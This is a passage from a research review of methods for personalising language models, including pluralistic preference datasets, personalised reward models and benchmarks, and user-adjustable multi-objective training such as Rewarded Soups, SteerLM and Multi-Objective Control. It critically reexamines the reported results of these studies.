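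PRISM can't show directly how often people disagree, because participants wrote their own prompts and nobody else judged the same answers. Its opening survey gives some idea. Participants rated the importance of factual, fluent and helpful answers at 86 to 89 out of 100 on average, with little spread, but value alignment averaged 54, with a standard deviation of 26. These ratings correlated only weakly with the reasons participants later gave for their choices, so asking users about their preferences in advance may not reveal much about what they will choose.

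Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, built Community Alignment with annotators in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India, who picked the best of four responses. The dataset has more judgements per person than PRISM, and some prompts that many people judged:

| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Rounds of judging | 27,172 | 233,319 |
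| Median rounds per person | 19 | 67 |
| Median conversations per person | 6 | 26 |
| Rounds in languages other than English | 1% | 66% |
| People who judged each prompt | 1 | At least 10 for 2,582 of the prompts |

Zhang and colleagues also surveyed 15,000 other people in the same countries. For each of 60 everyday prompts, the researchers selected responses that expressed contrasting values, such as a religious and a secular one, along with a balanced one. Preferences varied widely within every country and little between countries. Some of that variation is probably due to chance, because each person saw 20 prompts and their score on each of the two main contrasts was an average of only about seven choices. If people had chosen at random, their scores would still have had a standard deviation of at least 0.15 on the scale from 0 to 1.

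### How similar responses hide a preference

Suppose two users each tell a chatbot that they are struggling with a loss. One wants a reply that draws on their faith, and the other wants a secular one. If all the candidate replies are secular, the users' choices can't reveal this difference, however many they make.

Even when the candidate responses differ, learning a user's preferences takes many more choices if the differences are small. If a user gives warmth a weight of 1 in the Bradley–Terry model and two responses differ by a full point of warmth, the user picks the warmer one 73% of the time, and about 20 choices are enough to estimate the weight with a standard error of 0.5. If the responses differ by a tenth of a point, the user picks the warmer one 52.5% of the time, and the same precision takes about 1,600 choices.

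PRISM has this problem in the roughly 70% of its rounds that are later turns. Both answers in these rounds came from the same model, and Kirk and colleagues found that they were more alike in style and content and received closer ratings. Answers from different models can be similar too. Zhang and colleagues sampled sets of four responses from each of 21 models, and on average only 15% of the sets contained a response that expressed traditional values. When they asked a model to write four responses at once that "represent diverse values", 60% of the sets contained one. They call this *negatively correlated sampling*, because including one kind of response makes another of the same kind less likely, and used it for the opening turns of Community Alignment.

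They also tested whether models fail to learn preferences when the candidate responses are too similar. GPT-4o played annotators who consistently favoured one set of values, such as traditional ones, and chose between responses to PRISM's opening prompts. Language models trained on its choices between PRISM's original responses hardly shifted towards those values. When the candidates came from negatively correlated sampling, the trained models beat the models they started from in roughly 70–90% of comparisons. Human inconsistency can't explain the failure on PRISM's responses, because GPT-4o made the choices in both cases. But the experiment only covered broad cultural values. PRISM's responses could still differ enough to reveal other preferences, such as a taste for bluntness.

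### Synthetic users and five real annotators

Dong and colleagues compared eight methods on three datasets. Only the dataset of Reddit summaries has human judges, and the study used the five who had made the most judgements. Personal-LLM uses eight existing reward models as simulated users, and P-SOUPS has six synthetic users whose preferences conflict by design.

The datasets differ greatly in how much their users disagree. In P-SOUPS, at least one user dissented on almost every pair, and at least 30% of users opposed the majority on 98% of pairs. The corresponding figures were 87% and 16% for Personal-LLM, and 49% and 27% for the Reddit pairs.

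Annotators can disagree even if their tastes don't differ. Suppose all five Reddit annotators judged every pair, agreed completely on about half of them and chose at random on the rest. They would disagree on 49% of pairs, and at least two of the five would oppose the majority on 33%. These figures are fairly close to the real ones, even though the imaginary annotators have no individual tastes to learn.

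Accuracy with the most training data was as follows:

| Method | Personal-LLM | Reddit summaries | P-SOUPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ready-made reward model | 62% | 65% | 51% |
| Shared reward model | 74% | 64% | 49% |
| Shared reward model with the user's ID in the prompt | 72% | 61% | 50% |
| Separate reward model for each user | 86% | 62% | 80% |
| User embeddings, after Li and colleagues | 88% | 68% | 86% |
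| Variational preference learning (VPL) | 74% | 64% | 62% |
| Group preference optimisation (GPO) | 81% | 59% | 51% |
| Three of the user's past choices in the prompt | 51% | 49% | 48% |

User embeddings did best on all three datasets, beating the shared model by 37 points on P-SOUPS, 14 on Personal-LLM and 4 on the Reddit summaries. Only the Reddit gain is with real people, and it is smaller than it looks because the ready-made reward model reached 65% without any training on this data. With 1,000 training examples, user embeddings scored 57% on the Reddit summaries, 2 points below the shared model. They led by 6 points with 10,000 examples and by 4 with 35,000, but the typical PRISM participant judged only 19 rounds.

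The Reddit task also leaves little to personalise, since each of the five annotators agreed with the majority on 81–87% of pairs. We can't infer from the small gain for these annotators how much personalisation would help with requests for advice or opinions, where tastes may differ more.

In Personal-LLM, User 8 agreed with the majority on only 33% of pairs, and the shared model predicted its choices 35% of the time, which is worse than guessing. A separate reward model raised this to 71%. User embeddings reached only 57%, although they were more accurate than separate models on average. Training on everyone's data had again pulled the user-embedding model towards the majority. VPL's accuracy matched the shared model's to the nearest percentage point for all eight users, as one would expect if its encoder had collapsed in the way Kim and Kim describe.

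GPO was easily the best method for new users. It trains an extra network on many users to predict someone's choices from a few examples, so it needs no further training for a new user. With 30 pairs from each new Personal-LLM user it reached 83% accuracy, and with 100 it reached 85%, as high as separate reward models trained on the full data. The shared model scored 74%, and fine-tuning it on the new user's pairs lowered its accuracy to 71–73%. Using the reward model of the most similar existing user barely helped. However, Personal-LLM creates additional users by blending its eight reward models, so a new user's taste is probably a mixture of tastes already in GPO's training data. On the Reddit annotators, GPO was 5 points worse than the shared model, though that test did not involve new users.

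### Who pays the personalisation tax?

Dong and colleagues also introduced the idea of a *personalisation tax*. They took a reward model that was already good at recognising safe responses and sound reasoning, trained it further on users' preferences, and tested it again on RewardBench, a set of pairs in which one response is clearly better. They conclude that personalisation can harm safety and reasoning. Their own figures, which give accuracy on safety and then on reasoning, point to a different cause:

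| Reward model | Personal-LLM | Reddit summaries | P-SOUPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 92%, 84% | 92%, 84% | 92%, 84% |
| Shared, after training | 83%, 75% | 87%, 83% | 70%, 58% |
| Separate for each user, after training | 88%, 83% | 93%, 84% | 82%, 77% |

Separate reward models lost accuracy on both synthetic datasets, but the shared model lost more. On P-SOUPS, accuracy on safety fell by 10 points with separate models and by 22 with the shared one. So the losses seem to come from further training on this data, whether or not the model is personalised. The shared model may have lost more because P-SOUPS has contradictory labels for the same responses. On the Reddit summaries, the separate models lost no accuracy.

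A developer who trains a safe reward model on individual preferences still has to worry about a 10-point loss in safety. But a fair estimate of personalisation's effect compares the personalised model with a shared one trained on the same data, and here the personalised model scores higher. These figures describe only how reward models rank existing responses. Dong and colleagues did not use the reward models to train policies, so the effect on the safety of new text is unknown.

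### Inferring preferences from past messages

Many services have a record of what a user has asked before but not of which answers the user preferred. *Personalized RewardBench* tests reward models in this situation. It contains 2,830 questions about the arts, lifestyle and society, each from a different user. The source dataset supplies the user's earlier posts and a list of points that an answer should cover for that user. Gemini 3 Flash, a Google language model, wrote one answer that covered the points and one that avoided them, and a reward model is correct if it scores the first one higher. The users never chose between the answers, so the benchmark tests whether a reward model can identify the answer that covers the listed points, which may not be the one the user would have picked.

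Gemini 3 Flash itself had the highest accuracy, 75.94% on lifestyle questions. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored between 65% and 74%, depending on the subject. The benchmark paper concludes that leading reward models struggle with personalisation, but the models in this test had no information about the user, so their scores measure how often they can pick the right answer without knowing whom it is for. When Gemini 3 Flash could see the list of points, it was right 98–99% of the time.

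One reason profile-free accuracy is as high as 76% is that some of the listed points would improve an answer for anybody. Another is that the rejected answers were slightly worse in general. Human annotators rated their helpfulness at 4.30–4.55 on a five-point scale, compared with 4.89–4.97 for the preferred answers. The creators regard both as high quality and say that they differ only in personal fit, but a consistent difference of this size is enough for a reward model to rank many pairs correctly. The answers also differed in style. A simple classifier that saw only how often each answer used common words such as "the" and "of" picked the preferred answer 61–65% of the time. The reward models probably didn't rely much on wording, though, because their accuracy changed by no more than about 2 points when another model paraphrased all the answers.

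Putting the user's earlier posts into the prompt made reward models less accurate. It helped to train a separate model to turn the posts into a list of points the user would probably want covered. With this list, reward models recovered the lost accuracy and often did better than with no profile. Nam and colleagues similarly found that summaries of a user's history worked better than the history itself. Past messages contain useful information, but a reward model trained only on prompts and responses has not learned to extract it.

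The benchmark also includes VPL, GPO and other personalised designs, none of which exceeded 68% in the main comparison. This comparison is unfair to them because the benchmark has only one question per user, so they were trained on data from Chatbot Arena and adapted to work without the user's past choices. VPL, for instance, normally infers a user's taste from their earlier preference pairs, but here it received a written profile. In a further test, adding profile information raised accuracy in 12 of 15 cases with an 8-billion-parameter model but lowered it in 10 of 15 with a 3-billion-parameter one.

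The creators say that accuracy on their benchmark predicts how well a reward model will improve generated text. They used each of six reward models to pick the best of 16 responses from a small policy, and then to train the policy with PPO. Another language model checked the results against each user's list. The rank correlation between benchmark accuracy and text quality was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO, where 1 means an identical order. Two older benchmarks had lower correlations. With only six models, however, a random order would reach 0.37 or more about one time in four. The reward model with the lowest accuracy produced the second-best text in both tests. The PPO runs had no KL penalty, and two of the six policies ended up worse than the starting policy.

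### Twelve hundred people and no individual gain

The evidence so far includes the choices of only five real people, all Reddit annotators. Eldagla and colleagues used data from 200 people in Community Alignment and 1,029 in PRISM. Their method adds a personal adjustment for each user to a common reward. On Community Alignment, removing the personal adjustments changed accuracy by −0.07 ± 0.19 percentage points. The margin reflects variation between training runs, so it leaves out some of the uncertainty about whether the result holds for other people. Still, the test's roughly 9,000 held-out pairs should have been enough to reveal an average gain of 2 percentage points.

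They checked whether their settings had hidden a real effect. The method penalises large personal adjustments, but removing the penalty didn't help. Restricting the analysis to the people with the most data, 37 of whom had at least 250 pairs each, didn't help either.

Personal adjustments were no more useful for 60 new users. The common reward, trained without their choices, was right 66.6% of the time. Adjusting it to each new user lowered accuracy to 65.4% with five pairs per user and 66.1% with 50. The trade-off between bias and variance would explain this if people's tastes are close to the average or the model can't represent how they differ.

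People in Community Alignment seem to share many preferences. Eldagla and colleagues split 941 users into two halves and fitted a common reward to each. The reward from one half predicted the other half's choices 67.0% of the time, almost as well as that half's own reward, at 67.2%. However, the common reward from PRISM scored only 59.8% on Community Alignment, below the 63.6% of a ready-made reward model. The shared human preferences that the method learns may therefore partly reflect the prompts, the candidate responses or the kind of people in one dataset.

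The method did recover preferences planted in PRISM's data. When two groups of users had opposite preferences, a user's own reward correctly predicted which response they preferred 88% of the time, compared with 57% for the shared reward. But even the weakest planted preference separated the two responses in a typical pair by half the usual distance between responses, all in a single direction, so it is unknown how weak a preference the method can detect.

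### The correction to LoRe

This result conflicts with *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), which reported that shared basis rewards with personal weights predicted preferences more accurately and worked well for new users. Eldagla and colleagues could not reproduce the published accuracies. They attribute the difference to the formatting fault described earlier, which made rejected responses identifiable by their punctuation. The fault was in both the training and test data, so held-out accuracy did not expose it. It also caused all the basis rewards, which were supposed to represent different tastes, to detect the same punctuation. According to Eldagla and colleagues, private correspondence with Bose, Xiong and colleagues indicates that the fault affected the published figures.

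They found another error in LoRe's released code. LoRe has an option to keep its basis rewards close to the scoring layer of a ready-made reward model, but the code loaded part of an unrelated internal layer instead. With both problems fixed, LoRe memorised its training data on Community Alignment, predicting 99.5% of training pairs correctly but only about 61% of held-out pairs, 3 points below the ready-made reward model.

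This account comes from the team behind a competing method, but other researchers can check the formatting fault themselves. LoRe's published accuracies no longer count as evidence that it works with real people, and studies that reused its code for comparison may have the same fault. The correction doesn't refute the idea of shared features with personal weights, and Barreto and colleagues found that a similar design worked with synthetic users.

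### Why might the individual part be missing?

People's preferences about text may not be very stable. *PEBS* (2026) trained a shared reward model on PRISM that predicted the choices of people outside the training data 64.0% of the time. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten people repeated 68% of their choices three days later. If PRISM's participants were equally consistent, the best possible accuracy would be between 68% and 80%, depending on whether their inconsistency was concentrated in a few pairs or spread evenly. Personalisation could then improve on the shared model by at most 4 to 16 percentage points. Having participants in PRISM or Community Alignment repeat their choices would narrow this range.

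A shortage of judgements is a good explanation for PRISM but a weaker one for Community Alignment, where the 200 users had a median of 225 pairs each. Those pairs are not independent, because each choice of the best of four responses produces three pairs, so 225 pairs represent about 75 choices. That should be enough to detect a strong preference, but detecting a mild one can require 100 choices or more, even if the model has only one weight to learn.

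Similar candidate responses could also explain much of the result on PRISM. This is a less convincing explanation for Community Alignment, because Zhang and colleagues designed it to avoid the problem. However, they asked for responses with diverse values, which might still all have the same length and tone. If so, a user who mainly cares about brevity would have had little chance to show it.

The embeddings are a more serious concern. Eldagla and colleagues used the internal activations of an existing reward model, trained on many people's pooled preferences, without retraining it. Such a model may never have learned to represent the qualities on which people disagree. Barreto and colleagues' results suggest this, since their attempt to refit only the last layer of such a model failed. The planted preferences can't rule this out, because Eldagla and colleagues defined them in terms of the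 same activations, which guaranteed that the method had the information it needed. A better test would retrain the whole network on Community Alignment with a label for each user, then compare each person's reward with the common one and with another user's.

The studies that found an individual signal in real people's choices found a small one. Dong and colleagues gained 4 points on the Reddit summaries by retraining the network on a very large number of judgements. *SynthesizeMe!* improved language-model judges by 4.4% on Chatbot Arena, although some of that gain may have come from learning what users like in general. In *PERSONAJUDGE*, a person's own past judgements predicted their choices a few points better than other people's judgements did. This is the clearest sign that individual tastes exist and that past choices reveal them, because the comparison excludes gains that any user's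 data would have produced.

Predicting how people will rate text written for a particular user is also difficult. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) trained several reward models on human ratings of personalised responses, but their scores had a rank correlation of only about 0.3 with people's ratings. Large language models such as GPT-5.4 predicted the ratings about as well. Trained annotators agreed only moderately with one another, so no single score could have matched all their ratings.

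Average gains of 3 or 4 points could hide a large benefit for a few people with unusual tastes, as they would for user 8 in Personal-LLM, though that user is a reward model with perfectly consistent preferences. None of the five Reddit annotators disagreed with the majority as much as user 8 did, and in *PERSONAJUDGE* the people who disagreed with the majority most often were the hardest to predict.

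## Can a model be trained with adjustable trade-offs?

Someone whose choices are hard to predict may still be able to say what they want. Developers can split "good" into named attributes, such as helpfulness, brevity and humour, and let the user set how much each one counts, instead of inferring the user's taste from past choices. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2023) argued for this approach in *SteerLM* because ordinary RLHF fits a model to implicit values that users cannot change once it is running.

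Annotators can supply the feedback by rating each response on several scales. *HelpSteer* (2023) introduced a dataset of such ratings, which *ORBIT* (2026) describes as 37,120 responses, each rated from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Alternatively, developers can train or download a separate reward model for each attribute. Either way, each response gets a list of scores, $r_1,\dots,r_N$, instead of a single score.

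### The weighted sum and what it misses

The user supplies a weight $w_i$ for each attribute. The weights cannot be negative and sum to 1, and training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,r_i(x,y)\Big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

Barreto and colleagues combine reward features in the same weighted sum, but their system estimates the weights from the user's choices, and the features have no names. A weight means little on its own because its effect depends on the scale of the scores it multiplies. Doubling the humour reward model's scores would make humour count twice as much, even if the weights stayed equal.

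One policy *dominates* another if it scores at least as high on every attribute and higher on at least one. The *Pareto front* is the set of policies that no other policy dominates. Moving along the front to raise the score on one attribute always lowers the score on at least one other.

A weighted sum can miss parts of the front. Suppose a user asks why the sky is blue, and there are three possible replies: A is one plain line, B is a long comic monologue, and C is medium-length with one joke.

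| Reply | Brevity | Humour | Score with 0.3 on brevity | Score with 0.5 on brevity | Score with 0.7 on brevity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Neither A nor B dominates C, so all three replies are on the front. But C never has the highest weighted score, whatever the weights. If it scored 0.6 on both attributes, it would have the highest weighted score when the weights are close to equal. With its current scores, C would be chosen under a different rule, such as maximising the lower of the two attribute scores.

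A policy that writes A half the time and B half the time averages 0.5 on both attributes, so on average scores it dominates a policy that always writes C. The user who wanted something fairly short and fairly funny would still get one extreme or the other. The KL penalty stops the policy from jumping straight from all B to all A, but the change can still be abrupt. If A and B are the only replies, equally likely at the start, and $\beta$ is 0.1, the trained policy writes A 50% of the time at a brevity weight of 0.5, 88% at 0.6 and 98% at 0.7, so moving the slider would have almost no effect over most of its range.

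Researchers often compare fronts by *hypervolume*, the size of the region of score combinations that at least one policy in a set matches or beats, measured from a chosen reference point. With two attributes, this is an area. From a reference point of −1 on both attributes, replies A and B together cover an area of 3, and C adds 0.16. From a reference point of 0, A and B cover no area and C covers 0.16. The reference point therefore determines how much the middle of the front matters. Hypervolume also does not depend on which setting produced which text, so swapping the labels on the sliders would leave it unchanged.

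### One policy per attribute, then an average

The direct method is to train a new policy for every weighting of the attributes. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) gives the amount of training this requires as the reason for seeking another method. Weighting two attributes in steps of 0.1 would take 11 training runs, and weighting three would take 66.

*Rewarded soups* (Rame, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) reduced this to one training run per attribute. The method starts from one fine-tuned model and trains a separate copy on each reward, which gives parameters $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_N$. When the user chooses weights $\lambda_i$, the system averages the copies, parameter by parameter, into $\sum_i\lambda_i\theta_i$ and runs the result as a single model.

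It is not obvious that this should work, because a network's output is not a linear function of its parameters. The method relies on a condition called *linear mode connectivity*, which requires that for every reward $R_k$,

$$R_k\Big(\sum_i\lambda_i\theta_i\Big)\;\ge\;\sum_i\lambda_i R_k(\theta_i).$$

The condition requires that if one copy scores 2 for humour and the other scores 0, an equal blend scores at least 1. Rame and colleagues argue that this holds approximately when the copies have the same starting point and fine-tuning has not moved them far from it. It fails for networks trained from scratch.

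They tested the method on LLaMA-7B, with one reward model for the completeness of a summary and another for its factual accuracy. They measured the area between the front and an ideal point, so smaller is better. The averaged models needed only two training runs and nearly matched many separate weighted-sum runs, scoring 0.367 against 0.340 on news articles and 1.176 against 1.186 on Reddit posts. But Yang, Pan and colleagues (2024) later found in *Rewards-in-Context* that weighted-sum runs consistently beat averaged models for a general assistant.

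In *Personalized Soups*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to conflicting preferences. They wrote six instructions in three opposing pairs: suitable for a schoolchild or only for a PhD student, concise or exhaustive, and friendly or unfriendly. GPT-4 acted as the annotator, choosing between responses to 10,000 prompts according to one instruction at a time. The researchers trained a policy for each instruction, then averaged three policies to serve a user with one preference from each pair, which allows eight combinations. The P-SOUPS data, on which personalised reward models had such high accuracy, comes from this work. Each "user" in the data is GPT-4 following a one-sentence instruction, so learning the users' preferences means distinguishing between six instructions.

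Jang and colleagues compared six methods on 50 prompts for each of the eight users, with GPT-4 and then 24 crowdworkers as judges. The figures are average win rates against the other five methods:

| Method | Judged by GPT-4 | Judged by crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|
| Personalized Soups | 55.2% | 55.3% |
| One policy trained on all eight combinations | 52.5% | 58.7% |
| Imitation of the responses GPT-4 preferred | 53.0% | 52.2% |
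| Preferences in the prompt, no further training | 51.7% | 44.7% |
| Ordinary RLHF | 43.6% | 46.7% |
| Starting model | 44.0% | 42.4% |

GPT-4 ranked the averaged policies first, but people preferred the single policy trained on every combination, which won 56% of its direct comparisons with them. Both trained designs beat prompting by a wider margin when people judged than when GPT-4 did. However, the crowdworkers applied assigned criteria, such as unfriendliness, rather than their own tastes. Jang and colleagues had also used the same 50 prompts to choose which version of each trained policy to keep, which may have inflated the trained methods' results.

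Averaging is most useful when the list of preferences grows. When Jang and colleagues added "sassy" and "sarcastic", they had to train only two more policies, while the single policy needed retraining on all 16 combinations. GPT-4, which had also favoured the averaged policies before, then preferred them in 59% of comparisons. Personalisation also reduced general quality as judged by GPT-4, which ranked ordinary RLHF first.

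### Target scores in the prompt

SteerLM uses one language model and no reinforcement learning. Developers first train a separate model on human ratings to score each attribute of a response, and use it to label large collections of existing text. They then fine-tune the language model to reproduce each response given the prompt and the response's scores. As an optional last step, they have the language model write new responses and train it on those as well. After training, a user who wants a short, simple answer enters low values for verbosity and complexity.

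In NVIDIA's own evaluation, a 43-billion-parameter SteerLM model scored 655.75 on Vicuna, an automatic test of general quality. Guanaco 65B scored 646.25, and a LLaMA 30B trained with RLHF scored 612.75. The models differed in size and origin, and the test did not measure whether SteerLM's adjustable settings worked. In 2023, NVIDIA also released a 70-billion-parameter version with settings for creativity, complexity and verbosity.

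Fine-tuning of this kind teaches a model what text with given scores looks like, but does not penalise it for missing the scores a user requests. *HelpSteer2* (2024) identifies this weakness in the original SteerLM method and proposes SteerLM 2.0, which samples several responses from the trained model and uses a KL loss to move the model towards those that fit the request. *Controllable Preference Optimization* (2024) also puts target scores in the prompt, but follows the fine-tuning with a form of DPO that takes the targets into account. *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024) reports a worse problem. Its SteerLM model drifted far from the starting model and wrote text with very high perplexity, which means that a language model assigns the text low probability. The paper used a modified form of SteerLM training, so the modifications may have caused the problem.

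Rewards-in-Context applies the same idea to trade-offs. Developers score every training response with each reward model, put the scores in the prompt to one decimal place, and fine-tune a model on the result. Few responses in the data score near the top on several attributes at once, so the model writes 20,000 new ones from prompts with high target scores. The developers discard those that fall below a threshold on every attribute and fine-tune again on the rest.

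The user's weights still have to become target scores. With $N$ attributes, any attribute with a weight of at least $1/N$ gets the highest score found in the data, and the others get

$$N w_i\,(r_i^{\max}-r_i^{\min})+r_i^{\min}.$$

A user who gives helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and humour a weight of 0.3 is therefore requesting maximum helpfulness, with humour 60% of the way up its range. A user who weights them equally is requesting the maximum of both. Unequal weights lower the target for whichever quality the user cares about less.

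Yang and colleagues tested this with Llama-2 7B on 2,000 prompts and plotted average scores for pairs of attributes, such as humour and helpfulness. Rewards-in-Context achieved better trade-offs than averaged models or separate weighted-sum runs. It also took 153 GPU hours, compared with 623 for averaging and 1,477 for five weighted-sum runs.

### One policy trained on many weightings

The most recent of these designs, *Multi-Objective Control*, brings back reinforcement learning but still trains only one model. He, Yang and colleagues (2026) introduced it in *One Model for All*. An earlier framework, *Conditioned Language Policy*, had already trained a single policy for many trade-offs, and Multi-Objective Control adds a penalty for missing the requested balance.

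At each training step, the system draws a weighting at random from a fixed list, such as 0.3 for humour and 0.7 for helpfulness, and puts it in front of the prompt. The policy writes a response, one reward model per attribute scores it, and PPO updates the policy to increase

$$c_1\sum_i w_i J_i(\pi)\;-\;c_2\max\big(0,\;\mathrm{MSE}(\bar r,w)-\phi\big).$$

$J_i$ is the usual RLHF objective for attribute $i$, and $\bar r$ is the list of average scores. MSE is the mean squared difference between those scores and the weights. The tolerance $\phi$ is 0.1. The algorithm repeatedly recalculates $c_1$ and $c_2$ to find an update that improves both terms at once. A 7-billion-parameter model fits on a single graphics card.

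A simple game shows why the penalty might help. A fisherman has 200 turns, and on each he either fishes or gathers wood, succeeding half the time. Every split of his time brings in about 100 items in total, so the front is a straight line. With a weight of 0.6 on wood, the weighted sum is highest when he only gathers wood. In an experiment by He and colleagues, one goal tended to dominate under weighted-sum training, while Multi-Objective Control stayed close to the requested balance.

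For text, they compared the designs on two pairs of attributes. They measured control with Kendall's tau, the share of pairs of settings that come out in the right order minus the share in the wrong order:

| Method | Hypervolume, humour and helpfulness | Hypervolume, harmlessness and helpfulness | Kendall's tau for the two pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Objective Control | 14.2 | 10.2 | 1.00, 1.00 |
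| Rewards-in-Context | 6.7 | 9.3 | 0.78, 0.91 |
| Separate weighted-sum runs | 6.8 | 9.0 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| Rewarded Soups | 6.1 | 8.9 | 1.00, 0.96 |

He and colleagues write that their method controls the output significantly better than every baseline, but it only ties with the separate weighted-sum runs, which they tried at five settings. Its advantages are that it needs only one training run and reaches higher scores, mostly on humour and helpfulness. It also kept the scores in the right order at weightings between those used in training. Tau measures the order of the scores, not the distance between them, so a slider that hardly changed the text could still get a tau of 1.00. Because the ordering uses average scores, a user who turns humour up may not get a funnier reply to a particular question.

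Control weakened with three attributes. Tau averaged 0.66. For helpfulness it was 0.51, so roughly a quarter of pairs were in the wrong order. Rewards-in-Context averaged only 0.33. *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both* (2026) notes that most work on fine-grained control has tested one attribute at a time, which would hide this difficulty.

The penalty also has an odd target. He and colleagues rescale the scores so that an average response gets 1 on each attribute and a response two standard deviations below average gets 0. When a user sets both weights to 0.5, the penalty, taken literally, pushes the model towards text one standard deviation below average on both attributes, while the weighted sum pushes it towards higher scores. Training with the penalty alone cut hypervolume from 10.9 to 1.9 and eliminated control, with a tau of 0.02. The weighted sum alone gave a hypervolume of 6.3 and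 a tau of 0.56. The two terms clearly work together, but the penalty, which is supposed to provide control, does not do so by itself.

### Who checks the settings?

The tests of Rewards-in-Context and Multi-Objective Control score output with the same reward models used in training. These tests could not detect a failure like the one Stiennon and colleagues found, in which summaries got worse while their predicted scores rose. Human evaluation would be stronger evidence, as He and colleagues acknowledge, but they defend reward models as a substitute because the models learn from human preference pairs. That defence applies to ordinary text, but much less to text written to score well.

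Their own examples show the gap. One prompt asks how to get close to a crocodile without it snapping. With all the weight on helpfulness, the model suggests approaching slowly, distracting the animal with food or scaring it with a pole. With all the weight on humour, it recommends a really big hat. The balanced reply offers magical enchantments and leather armour. He and colleagues think such replies add light-heartedness without losing usefulness, but this one has lost nearly all the practical advice. The "helpful" reply never suggests keeping away. A reward model for humour can score the joke about the hat without measuring either problem. To find such side effects, researchers would need people, or at least reward models not used in training, to judge accuracy and safety at each setting.

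Another limit is that developers choose the attributes. Rame and colleagues show that some average of their policies will be best for a user, but only if the averages trace the Pareto front and the user's taste is a weighted sum of the rewards used in training. For example, adjusting a humour slider will not satisfy someone who mainly wants sources. In *NANO*, Fan, Lyu and colleagues (2022) argued that personal preferences, such as what news a particular person finds surprising, are often impossible to quantify in advance. They had two annotators train separate copies of GPT-2 by rating its sentences, with 64 labels each, and reported that the copies captured differences between the annotators. Two people is a very small sample, but the method did not require anyone to name what either annotator liked.

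Some attributes are not matters of taste. It is hard to see why anyone would want less helpfulness for its own sake, and a harmlessness slider lets users switch off a safeguard. Yang and colleagues warn that malicious users could request harmful scores, and they recommend additional checks and filters.

Users may not know their own weights either, as PRISM's opening survey suggested. They seem even less likely to answer reliably if asked whether humour should count for 0.3 or 0.4.

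Users don't have to know in advance which trade-off they want, because they can move a slider, read the result and move it again. A setting needs no history, so it works for new users, and they can change it between a birthday message and a letter to the bank. They can also see and easily change a wrong setting, but may never find out that a system has guessed their preferences wrongly. Rame and colleagues add that choosing the trade-off after training is more transparent than leaving it to engineers beforehand. I find this convincing as an argument for control, but less so for personalisation, which depends on whether people find settings that suit them.

 

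Small studies have begun to test adjustable trade-offs by giving people settings to change. In *Steerable Chatbots* (2025), participants reported their preferences on matters such as the cost and ambiance of a place, then used chatbots that took those preferences from a written prompt or a slider, or inferred them. In *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation* (2026), 12 people compared an interface called Malleable Prompting with ordinary written prompts to test whether it helped them control the text and see what each change did.

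*DimSteer* (2026) also addresses who chooses the attributes. The system samples several responses to the user's prompt, finds the main directions in which the model's internal activations differ between them, and turns each direction into a labelled slider. Sixteen people used these sliders and ordinary prompting with the same model, Qwen3.5-4B. One aim was to learn whether the sliders reveal qualities people want but had not thought to ask for.

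*Steerable Chatbots* and *DimSteer* both use activation steering, which changes the model's activations while it writes, instead of training it on attribute rewards. Their user studies can therefore show whether people benefit from sliders, but not whether Rewarded Soups, Rewards-in-Context or Multi-Objective Control would produce sliders that work. Testing that would take a similar study comparing sliders that control a reward-trained policy with a written prompt.

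## Does feedback training make a model easier or harder to steer by instruction?

Most people control a language model by describing what they want in a prompt. Feedback training has made models much better at carrying out ordinary requests, but it also makes some answers more likely than others. This could make the less favoured answers harder to get, even when someone asks for them outright.

### What InstructGPT gained

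A model trained only to predict text may respond to a request for five ideas by writing another request. Users often avoided this by putting a few worked examples in the prompt. When Ouyang and colleagues gave GPT-3 such examples, labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT's outputs to GPT-3's 71% of the time, down from 85% without the examples. On the Bradley–Terry scale, the gap shrank from 1.73 to 0.90, so the examples gave GPT-3 roughly half the improvement that came from training.

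Labellers also preferred InstructGPT 73% of the time to a version of GPT-3 that had only imitated human-written answers, so the feedback added something that demonstrations alone had not. The kinds of requests covered in training mattered too. Models trained on FLAN and T0, two collections of academic language tasks, won only 30% and 27% of comparisons with the same imitation-trained model. Almost half of the customers' prompts asked for a new piece of text, and the academic collections prepared models poorly for that.

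Some of the improvement carried over to unfamiliar requests. InstructGPT could summarise code and sometimes followed instructions in other languages, although both were very rare in its training data. When told to be respectful, it produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. The results are from 2022, and the labellers judged the overall quality of responses, not only whether they followed instructions.

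In a more recent study, *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) tested only whether models follow instructions. They gave each model everyday dilemmas with two possible actions, one for each side of a disagreement about values. They told the model to follow one side, then asked again and told it to follow the other. Llama-3.1 chose the requested action both times on 88% of the questions; a model that ignored the instruction would have scored zero. They report that GPT-4.1 mini and Gemma-4 also started out highly steerable.

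### Adapting to an unfamiliar person

An instruction such as "translate this into French" selects one of the model's existing abilities. Other prompts contain information that the model could not have had before. If someone wants an email in their own style, for example, the model has to infer that style from the examples they supply. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) uses the term *in-context steerability* for this ability to override a model's existing tendencies using new information in the prompt.

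To measure it, they assembled more than 90 tasks from over 40 sources, including people's survey answers, their preferences between chatbot responses, and numbers drawn at random from a distribution. Each prompt described a task and gave examples from a single source, such as one person's earlier answers, and the model had to predict the next one. They compared the pretrained and post-trained versions of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B. *Post-training* is everything developers do after the initial training to predict text, including learning from feedback.

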